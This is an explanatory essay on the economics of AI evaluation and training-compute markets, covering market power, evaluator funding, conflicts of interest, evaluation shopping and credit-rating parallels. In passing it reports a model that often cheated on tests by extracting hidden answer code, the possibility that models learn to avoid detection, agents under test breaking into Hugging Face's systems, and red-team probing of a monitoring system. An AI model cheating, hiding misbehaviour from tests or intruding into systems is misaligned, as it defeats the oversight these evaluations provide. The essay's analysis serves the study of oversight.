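# Competition in the markets for independent AI evaluation and for training compute

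## What is sold in these two markets, and what would make them competitive?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Developers, the companies that train these models, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They depend to varying degrees on two kinds of outside supplier. Cloud providers rent them training compute, meaning the chips, networking, electricity and day-to-day operation needed to train a model. Evaluators test developers' models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, or check developers' safety practices.

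People who want these markets to work better often want more suppliers in them, but a new supplier can also leave prices unchanged or push quality down. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends quickly increasing the number of outside assessors, provided that quality holds up. On the compute side, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) spent almost two years on a wider inquiry, its *Cloud services market investigation*, which ended in July 2025 with a recommendation to consider special regulation of Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Economists have fairly good tools for working out when another supplier would lower cost or raise quality in either market, and two concrete purchases help show what those tools measure.

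### Two purchases

In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, reported on its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR 2026). OpenAI gave METR access to the final model and a "railfree" version of it, let METR read the model's raw chain of thought (the text it produces while working toward an answer), and answered a questionnaire about risk. METR ran the model on a set of software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Based partly on other test scores that OpenAI shared, METR concluded that the model did not reach the level of self-improvement that OpenAI classes as critical.

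The developer is the buyer in such a deal, and Brundage and colleagues note that it can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Who pays for the work varies. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers all its outside assessors compensation, in money or in credits for using its models, that some decline it, and that payment never depends on the result. METR's report mentions no fee. The developer uses the findings when it decides on release, and customers, insurers, investors and governments also want to rely on any findings that become public. If the evaluator misses something, much of the harm falls on others who neither chose nor paid it, such as a firm whose network is attacked with the model's help.

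In a hypothetical example, a developer reserves 10,000 chips for a 90-day training run at 2.50 dollars per chip-hour, for a total of 21.6 million chip-hours, or 54 million dollars. The contract would typically fix the type and number of chips, the network that links them, the start date, and the minimum share of time the machines must be working. The developer buys the compute, uses the result, and bears most of the harm when quality is poor. In a large run, thousands of chips must stay synchronized, so one failed part can halt the job until engineers restart it from the last saved copy. If the machines are idle 5% of the time, the model is finished almost five days late, and the developer wastes 2.7 million dollars unless the contract provides for compensation.

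### Market power

Market power is a supplier's ability to hold price above cost, or quality below the competitive level, without losing the business. The usual measure of the price side is the Lerner index:

L = (P − MC) / P

P is the price and MC is the marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. The index is zero when price equals marginal cost, and it approaches one as the markup grows. For a profit-maximising monopolist, the index equals 1 divided by the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. A supplier whose customers cannot buy elsewhere faces a low elasticity and can sustain a large markup.

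The index is hard to apply to these two markets. Once a data centre is running, the marginal cost of a chip-hour is mostly electricity and upkeep, perhaps 50 cents in the example, which gives an index of 0.8. Before the data centre is built, the marginal cost includes the chips themselves. If that brings it to, say, 2 dollars, the index for the same provider at the same price is only 0.2. Evaluation is harder still, because an evaluator that declines payment has a price of zero, which leaves the index undefined. The formula also leaves out quality, which is where market power, or the lack of it, would matter most to people who rely on a safety test.

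Concentration is easier to observe than markups. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, is the sum of the squared percentage market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A market with a single supplier scores 100² = 10,000. One with five equal suppliers scores 2,000, and one with six scores 1,667. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, the authorities regard a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated and presume that a merger there is harmful if it adds more than 100 points (Department of Justice, *Guideline 1*). A merger of firms with shares a and b adds 2ab, so a firm with 20% that buys a firm with 5% adds 200. The 1,800 threshold dates from the 1982 guidelines. It is a rule of thumb for deciding which mergers to challenge, not the point at which prices start to rise.

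Conclusions about competition also depend on how the market is defined. The CMA studied public cloud infrastructure in general, which is much broader than the rental of AI chips, so a provider's share of the cloud market is weak evidence of its share of AI chip rental.

The market's boundaries are even harder to draw when suppliers differ. Under quality differentiation, all buyers would rank suppliers the same way at equal prices. Everyone prefers a cluster that fails less often, and everyone who wants the truth prefers an evaluator that makes fewer mistakes. When suppliers differ in ways that are a matter of taste or specialism, buyers rank them differently. One developer wants chips its engineers have already written software for, while another wants a site close to its stored data. The outside assessments that OpenAI lists for its model GPT-5 include work on long unsupervised tasks, deception,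 laboratory biology and offensive hacking, and a group that is excellent at one of these may be useless at another. If six evaluators of equal size serve the market, the HHI is 1,667, which is below the threshold. But if they are really two specialists in each of three fields, the HHI in each field is 5,000, and a seventh evaluator specialising in hacking would not give developers more choice in biology.

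### Can the mere threat of entry do the job?

A high HHI need not mean high prices. In a 1982 book, William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig argued that even a monopolist may behave well if other firms could easily take its place. Contestability is the degree to which the threat of entry disciplines the suppliers already in a market. Baumol (1982), in *Contestable Markets*, the lecture in which he presented the theory, defined a perfectly contestable market as one that firms can enter freely and leave without cost. Entry can be expensive and still be free in his sense, provided the newcomer has no disadvantage in technology or perceived quality against the incumbent and can sensibly judge its prospects by the incumbent's current prices. Exit is free if the newcomer has no sunk costs, meaning it can recover all its spending when it leaves. The newcomer must also be able to enter, sell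 and leave before the incumbent changes its prices, which Baumol called hit-and-run entry.

Another invented example illustrates the argument. Buyers want 100 − P units of a service when the price is P. A firm pays 20 to supply each unit, plus a fixed cost of 1,200 for equipment that it can hand back at no loss. Average cost is therefore 20 + 1,200/Q, which falls as output Q rises, so one firm can serve the market more cheaply than two.

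| Price | Units sold | Average cost | Profit | Lerner index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 50 | 400 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 50 | 44 | 300 | 0.60 |
| 40 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 39 | 61 | 39.67 | −41 | 0.49 |

1. A monopolist with nothing to fear charges 60 and earns 400.
2. A rival rents the same equipment, charges 59, takes all the customers and earns 399. If the incumbent hits back, the rival returns the equipment and keeps what it has made.
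3. The incumbent can foresee this, so 60 is not a price it can hold. The same goes for 59, 58 and every other price that leaves a profit.
4. At 40 price equals average cost and profit is zero. Anyone who undercuts that price loses money, so the incumbent is safe there.

One firm serves the whole market and earns only a normal return. Its Lerner index is still 0.5 because its price must cover the cost of equipment, so a positive index should not be treated as proof of abuse. Baumol argued that once two or more firms sell the same product in a perfectly contestable market, price must fall to marginal cost. He warned that real markets are rarely, if ever, perfectly contestable, and offered the idea as a benchmark.

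The best-known objection comes from Stiglitz (1987), who showed in *Technological Change, Sunk Costs, and Competition* that even tiny sunk costs can stop the threat of entry from keeping prices near cost. If the buyers and the cost of 20 per unit stay the same, but an unrecoverable entry cost of 1 replaces the returnable equipment, the incumbent, which has already paid the entry cost, can charge 60. A rival knows that if it enters, the two firms will undercut each other until the price reaches 20, where neither earns anything on its sales. The rival would lose its entry cost of 1, so it stays out. The incumbent keeps charging 60 and earns 1,600 a period on its sales, whereas under contestability theory the price would be barely above 20.

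Baumol and Stiglitz differ mainly on what happens to prices just after entry. In Baumol's account the entrant makes its money before the incumbent reacts, while in Stiglitz's the incumbent reacts at once. Stiglitz concluded that the more fiercely firms would compete after entry, the weaker the threat of entry is beforehand. If the two firms would instead avoid competing hard, entry is profitable, but customers gain little from it. Stiglitz pointed out that subsidizing the entrant could in principle leave customers better off, but he was not convinced that such subsidies are desirable in general.

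The share of spending that is sunk varies by asset. In Stiglitz's example, an airline can resell an aircraft but not its advertising or route planning. AI chips look somewhat like the aircraft because other firms will buy or rent them, although they lose value as newer chips appear. Buildings and power connections are harder to move. A cloud provider may also be able to sign a customer at a fixed price before it orders the chips, which would remove the threat of a price war that keeps Stiglitz's rival out of the market. An evaluator owns little equipment. It spends its money on developing test tasks, learning how a particular developer's systems work, and building a reputation, and it can sell hardly any of that if it closes.

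A rival that enters the market still has to win customers. A switching cost is what a customer loses in money, time or performance by changing supplier. In compute, it includes engineers' time, delay, and egress fees, which are charges for moving data out of a cloud provider's network. Suppose the developer with the 10,000 chips would lose $5.4 million by moving its next 90-day run elsewhere. Spread over 21.6 million chip-hours, that is 25 cents per chip-hour. If an equally good rival charges $2.25 per chip-hour, the current provider can charge $2.50 and keep the business. A developer that changes evaluators has to arrange confidentiality and access again, and its new results are less comparable with those for its earlier models.

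### What the buyer can judge

Economists classify goods by when, if ever, the buyer can judge their quality. A buyer can inspect a search good, such as clothes, before paying, and learns the quality of an experience good, such as wine, by consuming it. Both examples come from *The Economics of Credence Goods* (2011), by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), by Darby and Karni, added the credence good, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even afterwards. In the paper's standard example, a repaired car runs again, but the owner cannot tell whether it needed the new part.

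Training compute is partly a search good and partly an experience good. A developer can read the chip type and price in the contract and run a short trial job. Within days of starting the real run, it knows how much work the machines do per hour and how often they fail. Security is closer to a credence good, because a developer may never learn that somebody copied its model from the provider's machines.

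Evaluation is close to the other end of the scale, at least for the public. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make sure that results mean much outside the test settings. Even the people who run a test can be very uncertain about its results, as METR was with GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways and considers none of the results robust. The figure was 11.3 hours when it counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours (with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400) when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

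Waiting to see whether a model causes a disaster does not settle the matter either, because an unsafe model may, by luck, cause none. METR adds that if later models misbehave much less in tests, they may have learned to avoid detection, and an ordinary test before release cannot rule that out. Outside readers know even less. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely includes the exact test conditions or shows whether anyone softened or withheld a bad finding.

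Markets for credence goods don't always fail. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, showed that prices alone can keep experts honest if customers are alike, it is costly to get the diagnosis from one expert and the treatment from another, and either the customer can verify what the expert did or the law makes the expert liable for doing too little. The last condition is difficult to meet when the evidence is confidential. Their model also leaves out the case in which customers cannot see how much effort went into the diagnosis, and an evaluation is almost entirely diagnosis. A developer can compare an evaluator's findings with its own internal tests, so it can tell a thorough evaluator from a superficial one better than the public can. But because it has a product to release, it may not always prefer the thorough one.

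## Who sells independent AI evaluation, who pays, and what does it cost?

Even a developer that wants a thorough evaluator has few to choose from. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of frontier developers, reports in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that few outside organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely.

The Forum's report sorts that work by purpose. In confirmation, the evaluator checks the developer's own tests. It may rerun them, ask whether they measure the right thing (a quiz about pathogens may only show that a model knows microbiology), or check whether the results support the developer's conclusion. In robustness work, the evaluator chooses its own methods, including attempts to get around the model's safeguards. In supplementation, the evaluator provides the developer with expertise or extra staff.

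A developer that buys extra expertise wants the right answer for its own use, like any company that hires a consultant. Independent confirmation of the developer's results can also catch mistakes, but much of its value comes from convincing outsiders, who are least able to judge its quality. Who pays the evaluator therefore matters most when the evaluator is confirming results.

### The suppliers

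According to CNBC (2026), the small groups that developers now turn to, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, are mostly non-profits. Apollo focuses on deception, SecureBio on biological risks, and Irregular, a company, on hacking.

METR is funded mainly by donations. Its donors include The Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), foundations such as Pew and Packard, pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's, and individuals. It also receives money from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office. METR has taken no funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers. It does use a significant quantity of free tokens (the units of text by which developers measure use of their models) for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

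Companies that evaluate AI have other sources of income. Vals AI, a for-profit startup, builds tests of how well models perform industry-specific tasks. Faculty is owned by the consulting firm Accenture. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Faculty's staff would work inside Anthropic to test its safeguards. Anthropic said it would pay Accenture directly, although it thinks the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term.

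Scale AI mainly sells training data, so the developers whose models it might test are also potential customers of its main business. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reports that the institute still chose Scale in February 2025 as the first outside evaluator authorised to test models on the institute's behalf. Scale argued that governments would otherwise have to spend time and money on their own testing infrastructure and would still not meet demand.

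The US institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Department of Commerce. Like AISI, it also tests models itself, and the two published their first joint evaluation, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in November 2024. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, distinguishes four ways to develop an evaluation: by a government, by a government working with a contractor, by an outside group with a grant, or by the AI company. A public institute may take part in the first three. One supplier can also fund another, as AISI has done with METR.

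Benchmark publishers sell something closer to a finished product, a fixed set of questions that anyone with access can put to any model. The best-documented case of a developer paying for one is FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, by the research group Epoch AI, explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 questions, owns them, and can see the questions and solutions for all but 50. The 50 serve as a check, because a much higher score on the other 250 would suggest that the developer had trained the model on them. Epoch approached several other funders before it reached the agreement with OpenAI.

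Epoch AI also takes paid work from industry. In *Support us*, it promises to disclose research sponsorship and data access agreements, and it aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that it does not subsidise its partners. It invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks within a diversified portfolio, which gives it a small financial interest in the success of the industry it measures, even when no developer pays for a given project.

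### How much of the testing comes from outside?

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a preliminary mapping for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, gives the broadest count of evaluations. It covers 75 public system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's tests and risks, and links each of the 519 evaluations cited in them to the organisation that ran it and that organisation's funders. Of these evaluations, 68% are internal, which leaves roughly 166 that are not. The same outside evaluators appear in different developers' cards, and some receive money from the developers they help evaluate.

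The mapping also shows that a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources supplies the money, and that funding is significantly more concentrated than chance alone would produce. The comparison with chance matters because some funders will appear dominant in any small network. If ten evaluators each draw two funders at random from a pool of ten, the average funder supports two evaluators, but more than 70% of the time at least one funder will support four or more. A funder that supports four of the ten is therefore weak evidence of unusual concentration. Chance would produce a funder that supports seven less than 1% of the time, so finding one would be much stronger evidence.

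When a few donors supply most of the funding, a new evaluator gives developers another supplier to choose from, but the public still depends on the same donors' willingness to pay for unwelcome findings. For example, six evaluators of equal size have an HHI of 1,667, but if two donors each supply half of the money, the HHI for funders is 5,000. Adding a seventh evaluator funded by the same two donors lowers the HHI for evaluators but not for funders.

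The 68% comes from a simple count, which gives a quick run of a public benchmark the same weight as a month of work by specialists. Outside testing could also be more common than the system cards show, because developers write the cards and can leave out tests they commissioned privately, and a public institute may report to its government without publishing. If evaluators do not disclose all the money they receive from developers, the corporate share of funding is higher than it appears.

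The count is also a poor measure of the depth of the evaluations. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that most outside evaluations have given evaluators no access to developers' live internal systems, so a card that lists many outside tests may still contain little evidence about how the developer uses the model internally.

### Budgets

METR's funding has grown quickly. In October 2024, The Audacious Project committed about $38 million to Project Canary, a collaboration between METR and the research institute RAND. RAND (2024) expected the project's shared methods and tools to make it significantly easier for newer organisations to enter the field. METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, according to a tax filing cited by CNBC. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR told donors that it could make excellent use of around $5 million in 2026 for each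 of its three main lines of work, or about $15 million in all. By 14 August 2026 it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, according to a notice in METR's *Updates*.

That is about five times the 2024 figure in half the time, but commitments are promises that may be spread over several years, while contributions are what METR recorded for a single year. Non-profit income is also uneven from year to year. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a Substack newsletter by itbb, gives Redwood Research's revenue as $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, a year in which it spent $2.9 million. If those figures are right, the drop may reflect accounting rather than a loss of donor interest, since US non-profits often record a multi-year grant in the year the donor promises it. A single year's revenue is therefore a poor guide to how much evaluation an organisation can supply.

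Vals AI, which raised its money from investors, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026. Its chief executive told CNBC that it had grown from eight employees to roughly 30 during the year. Investors expect a return, so Vals will eventually need more revenue from customers than METR, which relies on donors and has to keep them.

METR may now be limited more by hiring than by money. It has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and its chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that it was struggling to hire enough researchers, as reported in Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. If few people can do the work and training more takes years, some of any sudden rise in funding will go to higher salaries and to hiring researchers away from other evaluators, so the number of evaluations will grow more slowly than budgets.

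### What goes into the cost of an evaluation

Evaluators publish few prices, so the cost has to be pieced together from its parts.

Staff are expensive because evaluators recruit from the same pool as developers. METR advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs" on its *Careers* page. But the team on a single job can be very small. In a project that METR published in March 2026, one employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. One person from METR and one from Redwood spent three weeks on a similar exercise at OpenAI.

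Test tasks are mainly a fixed cost. The evaluator has to write each one, check that a solution exists, and make sure the automatic scoring works. In December 2023, METR tried to buy in some of this work by offering bounties for task ideas, detailed specifications and tested implementations. Once the tasks exist, the evaluator can use them on every developer's models, so the cost per evaluation falls as the number of evaluations rises. This favours a few large suppliers in each specialism, as in the earlier pricing example. The advantage fades as tasks become too easy or their solutions leak, and the evaluator then has to pay for new ones.

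A measure such as METR's time horizon also needs human baselines, which are records of how long skilled people take to do the same tasks. In a hypothetical example, each task takes a programmer 16 hours at $100 an hour, and the evaluator wants three people to attempt it. Baselines then cost $4,800 for one task and $240,000 for a set of 50. Better models require longer tasks, and the cost of baselines rises in proportion to task length. If the tasks had to take 160 hours each, baselines for the set would cost $2.4 million.

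Security also burdens evaluators in ways that are hard to see in a budget. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. An evaluator that works this way cannot freely move people between projects or ask colleagues outside a project for help. METR also had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either case.

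The remaining cost is computing power, both to run the model under test and to analyse what it did. The Frontier Model Forum warns that fully replicating a developer's tests takes substantial time and computing resources, but it doesn't say how much they cost. One inquiry in the summer of 2026 gave a figure.

### An inquiry with no fee and $400,000 in credits

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI let two METR employees and one Redwood employee on contract to METR work on its premises for a total of six days to investigate the agents' behaviour. METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August. METR took no payment, but it accepted free credits for OpenAI's models and estimates that it used roughly $400,000 worth.

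Most of the work was reading about 1,300 extremely long transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent to one another. The investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR itself describes as often unreliable. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026), the credits were spent on a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. The two models might share blind spots, though nothing published so far shows that this distorted the findings.

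Suppose a researcher costs an evaluator $500,000 a year, or about $2,000 per working day. If all three investigators had worked full time on the inquiry for the four weeks between their first visit and publication, their time would have cost about $120,000, less than a third of the value of the credits. The developer can therefore pay most of the cost of such an inquiry even when the evaluator charges nothing for its staff.

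Whether the credits amount to payment is debatable. METR's staff could not keep them as personal income, and they cost OpenAI less than their list price if that price includes a markup. They also made a more thorough inquiry possible, so a developer that wanted a superficial one would have had reason to give fewer. But $400,000 for one inquiry is about 3% of the contributions METR received in 2024. If OpenAI had refused the credits, a poorer evaluator could not have replaced them with its own money and would have had to examine fewer transcripts. The free tokens METR uses for general research and engineering look more like income, because they replace spending that donations would otherwise have to cover.

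With $71 million in new commitments, METR could probably afford to pay for such credits, but it would still depend on OpenAI. The company also supplied unusually high rate limits, which determine how much text a user can process per hour, and it would probably object if an evaluator sent OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a competitor's model. METR writes in a footnote that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that the fear of discouraging them from inviting outsiders in affected some of its judgment calls in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. It would have had the same fear if it had paid for all the tokens it used.

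### Do shared funders and careers undermine independence?

Most arguments about conflicts of interest concern money that developers pay directly to evaluators. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) add that evaluators' staff can also have conflicts of interest. Some come from AI companies and may still own shares they cannot yet sell, while others may hope for a job at a company they are assessing.

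*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) extends the criticism to the whole sector. The essay responds to an open letter in which the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, asked developers to rely on evaluators that are "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, that the charities set up or support evaluators, and that staff move freely among all three. He names a METR board member who was a founding adviser to Transluce. His main example is Page Hedley, who runs the organisation Guidelight, and previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy. Longview's pooled funds are among METR's listed donors.

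Bak-Coleman then applies METR's conflict-of-interest test to the evaluators. The test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details of staff members' potential conflicts would have materially less trust in an assessment. He thinks the answer would be obvious if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators had a green-sounding name, and he doubts that placing a non-profit between the evaluators and the companies they evaluate removes the influence. He expects some to respond that particular people have sold their shares or given them to charity, but says his concern is the structure, including whether the public can see it as legitimate.

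METR's rules address part of this concern. It refuses money from AI companies and donations from frontier developers' employees, draws on a range of foundations, individuals and public bodies, and promises to disclose conflicts that it cannot remove. But the rules cover current employees and direct funding, so they do not exclude a donor who has invested in a developer, which is the link that worries Bak-Coleman. He also applies the test to an entire network of organisations, although its wording covers only the staff on a particular assessment and how they contributed to it.

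His evidence is a set of connections that he charted with extensive help from AI and says is not exhaustive. He does not cite a case of an evaluator softening a finding for a donor, or compare results from evaluators inside and outside the network. Some of the overlap would exist without improper influence, because people who know how to test frontier models often learned it at the companies that build them. A rule against hiring those people would make evaluators look more independent but might make their evaluations worse.

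It is also unclear which way the shared funding would bias evaluators. An investor in AI companies gains if evaluators find few problems, while a charity that exists because its donors fear AI catastrophe may prefer to support evaluators who find many. Bak-Coleman traces much of the evaluators' money to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has made AI risk one of its main causes, so both pressures could act on the same organisation. They might partly cancel out, but an outsider reading an evaluator's report has no way to tell by how much.

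## Do more competing evaluators make findings more accurate or less?

An outsider who cannot tell how one evaluator is biased can still compare its findings with those of others. Evaluators that use different methods and answer to different donors are unlikely to all make the same mistakes, and each has a reason to look for errors in the others' work. Many proposals for private oversight of AI rely on this rivalry. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes their rationale, that competition will push government-licensed assessors to write better technical standards and keep them current. The essay is sceptical because developers would typically choose and pay those assessors.

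Economists have studied competition among assessors in markets such as credit ratings, car inspections and company audits. When competition increased, accuracy fell in some of these markets and rose in others.

### What a reputation is worth

In 1981, the economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler explained why a supplier might provide quality that no court could enforce. The supplier charges more than its costs, and it keeps earning that profit as long as customers trust it. If they catch it cheating, the profit stops. For an evaluator that could soften a finding to please a developer, a simple version of the condition for honesty is:

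q × π / r > G

Here π is the yearly profit the evaluator earns from its reputation, and r is the rate at which the evaluator discounts future profits, so π/r is what the reputation is worth today. q is the chance that the softening is discovered, and G is what the evaluator gains by softening the finding.

Suppose an evaluator's reputation earns it $1 million in profit a year. At a 10% discount rate, that reputation is worth $10 million. If softening a finding carries a 30% chance of being exposed and losing the reputation, the expected loss is $3 million, which is more than the $2 million the evaluator would gain. If new rivals then halve the yearly profit, the expected loss falls to $1.5 million and softening becomes profitable, even though the evaluator's staff and tests haven't changed.

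Competition can also make findings more accurate. A monopolist caught publishing inaccurate findings may keep its customers because they have nowhere else to go. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, cite a 2002 model by Johannes Hörner in which losing its reputation threatens a firm only if its customers can leave. An evaluator might therefore become more honest when it gets its first rival, but less honest if several more enter the market. Becker and Milbourn conclude that, for credit ratings, reputation works best when competition is modest.

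Evaluators funded by donations have no profits to protect, but the prospect of future grants can similarly discourage them from softening their findings. Donors would presumably stop funding an evaluator they caught doing so, but if more evaluators shared the same donors, each would have smaller grants to lose. An evaluator that takes no fee also has less to gain from pleasing a developer, although it may still want the developer to invite it back. A public institute's budget depends on ministers and legislators, so rivals hardly threaten its income, but they may never notice a softened finding.

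### Publishing the best of five

Adding evaluators can leave the public misled even when every evaluator is honest. In evaluation shopping, a developer obtains several assessments, or chooses among assessors, and uses the most favourable. Becker and Milbourn summarise two models of the same practice in credit ratings, and competition makes the problem worse in both. In Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp's 2009 model, more complex assets lead to more shopping, which biases the ratings that investors see. In Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro's 2012 model, agencies inflate ratings more when more investors take them at face value.

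In a hypothetical example, a model's true safety score is 60 out of 100, and evaluators' errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points. If the developer commissions several evaluations and publishes only the highest score, the expected overstatement is 2.8 points with two evaluators, 4.2 with three and 5.8 with five, compared with zero for a single evaluator. The overstatement is proportional to the standard deviation of the errors. If the developer publishes all n scores, readers can take the average, which is unbiased and has a standard deviation of 5/√n points.

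| Evaluators | Expected score if only the best appears | Standard deviation of the average if all appear |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 62.8 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 64.2 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 65.8 | 2.2 |

The consequences are more serious if there is a pass mark. Suppose a developer may release a model only if it scores above 65. A single evaluator would wrongly pass this model 16% of the time. If five evaluators test it and the developer can choose which result to use, at least one would pass it 58% of the time. The average of all five would exceed 65 only about 1% of the time.

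Selective publication does less damage if readers know how many evaluations were done. A reader who knows that a score is the best of five, and roughly how large the errors are, can subtract 5.8 points. The corrected score has a standard deviation of about 3.3 points, which is larger than that of the average of all five but smaller than that of a single evaluation. A rule that only required developers to disclose how many evaluations they had commissioned would therefore recover some of the benefit of having several evaluators.

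The calculation also assumes that evaluators' errors are independent, which is unlikely if they learned their trade at the same companies or reuse one another's test tasks. If the correlation between any two evaluators' errors is 0.5, the average of five has a standard deviation of 3.9 points instead of 2.2, and adding more evaluators cannot bring it below 3.5.

Selection can exaggerate danger as well as safety. If all five evaluators publish, but donors and journalists notice only the most alarming result, the score they remember will be 5.8 points too low on average.

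### Fitch and the corporate bond market

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a company is to default on its debts. The company that issues a bond usually pays for the rating, while investors read it for free. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated the business, until a third agency, Fitch, expanded, partly through mergers. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its share grew faster in some industries than in others, and Becker and Milbourn used those differences to measure how Moody's and S&P responded.

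Becker and Milbourn studied 24 industries from 1995 to 2006, and controlled for lasting differences between industries and for anything that affected all of them in the same year. When Fitch's market share was 14 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher, companies' ratings from S&P were 0.19 steps higher on average, equivalent to moving about one company in five up a step, for example from A− to A. When they also controlled for each company's finances and lasting characteristics, the effect shrank to about one company in nine and was only weakly significant. For individual bonds, it was about one in 17.

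The ratings also contained less information when Fitch's share was high. They explained less of the variation in bond yields and were worse at predicting default. In one of Becker and Milbourn's calculations, companies with speculative ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with investment-grade ratings when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high. This loss of information matters because higher ratings alone would do little harm if every investor knew how much to discount them.

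Becker and Milbourn think these results probably arose because the incumbents expected lower future profits and so had less reason to protect their reputations. Ratings also rose more for companies with more debt, as one would expect if agencies were giving customers what they wanted. Ratings shopping is a poor explanation, because Moody's and S&P rate essentially all taxable corporate bonds issued publicly in the US, whether or not the issuer pays. A company can therefore add a Fitch rating but cannot suppress the other two.

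It is less certain that Fitch's growth caused the change. Fitch might have grown fastest in industries where default was becoming harder to predict, but Becker and Milbourn found that accounting figures predicted default just as well there as elsewhere. Bae, Kang and Wang controlled for industry characteristics that the data do not record in *A Reexamination of the Effect of Fitch's Market Share on Credit Ratings* (2015). They found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings, and concluded that competition does not inflate ratings. If they are right, Becker and Milbourn's result on rating levels does not hold, but that alone would not explain why ratings predicted default less well.

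The effect may also depend on who enters. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* covers ratings of governments' debt from 2000 to 2016. In its data, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ratings after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. DBRS appears to have been fairly lenient, so S&P and Moody's were not simply copying the most generous rival. The results also suggest that stronger regulatory pressure made agencies less tempted to inflate ratings to win business.

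The danger of developers shopping for favorable evaluations is probably greater than the evidence from corporate bonds suggests. An agency can rate a listed company from its public accounts, but an evaluator needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model. Becker and Milbourn point out that issuers of structured products, such as securities backed by bundles of mortgages, can avoid a rating by withholding information. A developer can avoid an evaluation in much the same way by refusing access to the model, even if a donor or government pays the evaluator.

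The reputation argument applies less well to AI evaluation. It applies most directly to evaluators that earn fees from developers, and it depends on someone catching their errors. Becker and Milbourn tested predictions of default on almost 19,000 yearly observations of companies. Only about 1% ended in default, but that was enough to compare ratings with outcomes. There is no similar record of AI disasters for checking an evaluator's past reports. Catching errors will therefore probably depend on other evaluators repeating the work, which a new evaluator could make more common.

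### Insurers, cars and company accounts

Ratings of insurance companies are a more hopeful example. According to Becker and Milbourn, Neil Doherty, Anastasia Kartasheva and Richard Phillips found that these ratings became more informative when S&P entered a market that A.M. Best had had to itself. In the version of their study published in 2012, they report that S&P required more of an insurer than A.M. Best did for a similar grade. The insurers that sought a second rating tended to be better than average for their existing grade, and a tougher assessor could distinguish them from weaker companies with the same grade.

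A careful AI developer might likewise choose a tougher evaluator to prove that its safeguards were better than a competitor's. This would work whether developers, donors or governments paid for the evaluation, but only if customers and investors knew which evaluator was tougher. If they treated every favourable report as equally convincing, the developer would gain nothing from the harder test.

Competition also seems to help among equity analysts, who forecast companies' performance for investors. Becker and Milbourn cite work by Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk that found positive effects. Investors pay for the forecasts indirectly, and the forecasts are short-term, so errors soon become visible. Corporate bonds, by contrast, often receive their first rating ten or twenty years before they mature. Donor-funded evaluators, like equity analysts, are not paid by the company they assess,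 but they wait at least as long as rating agencies to find out whether they were right.

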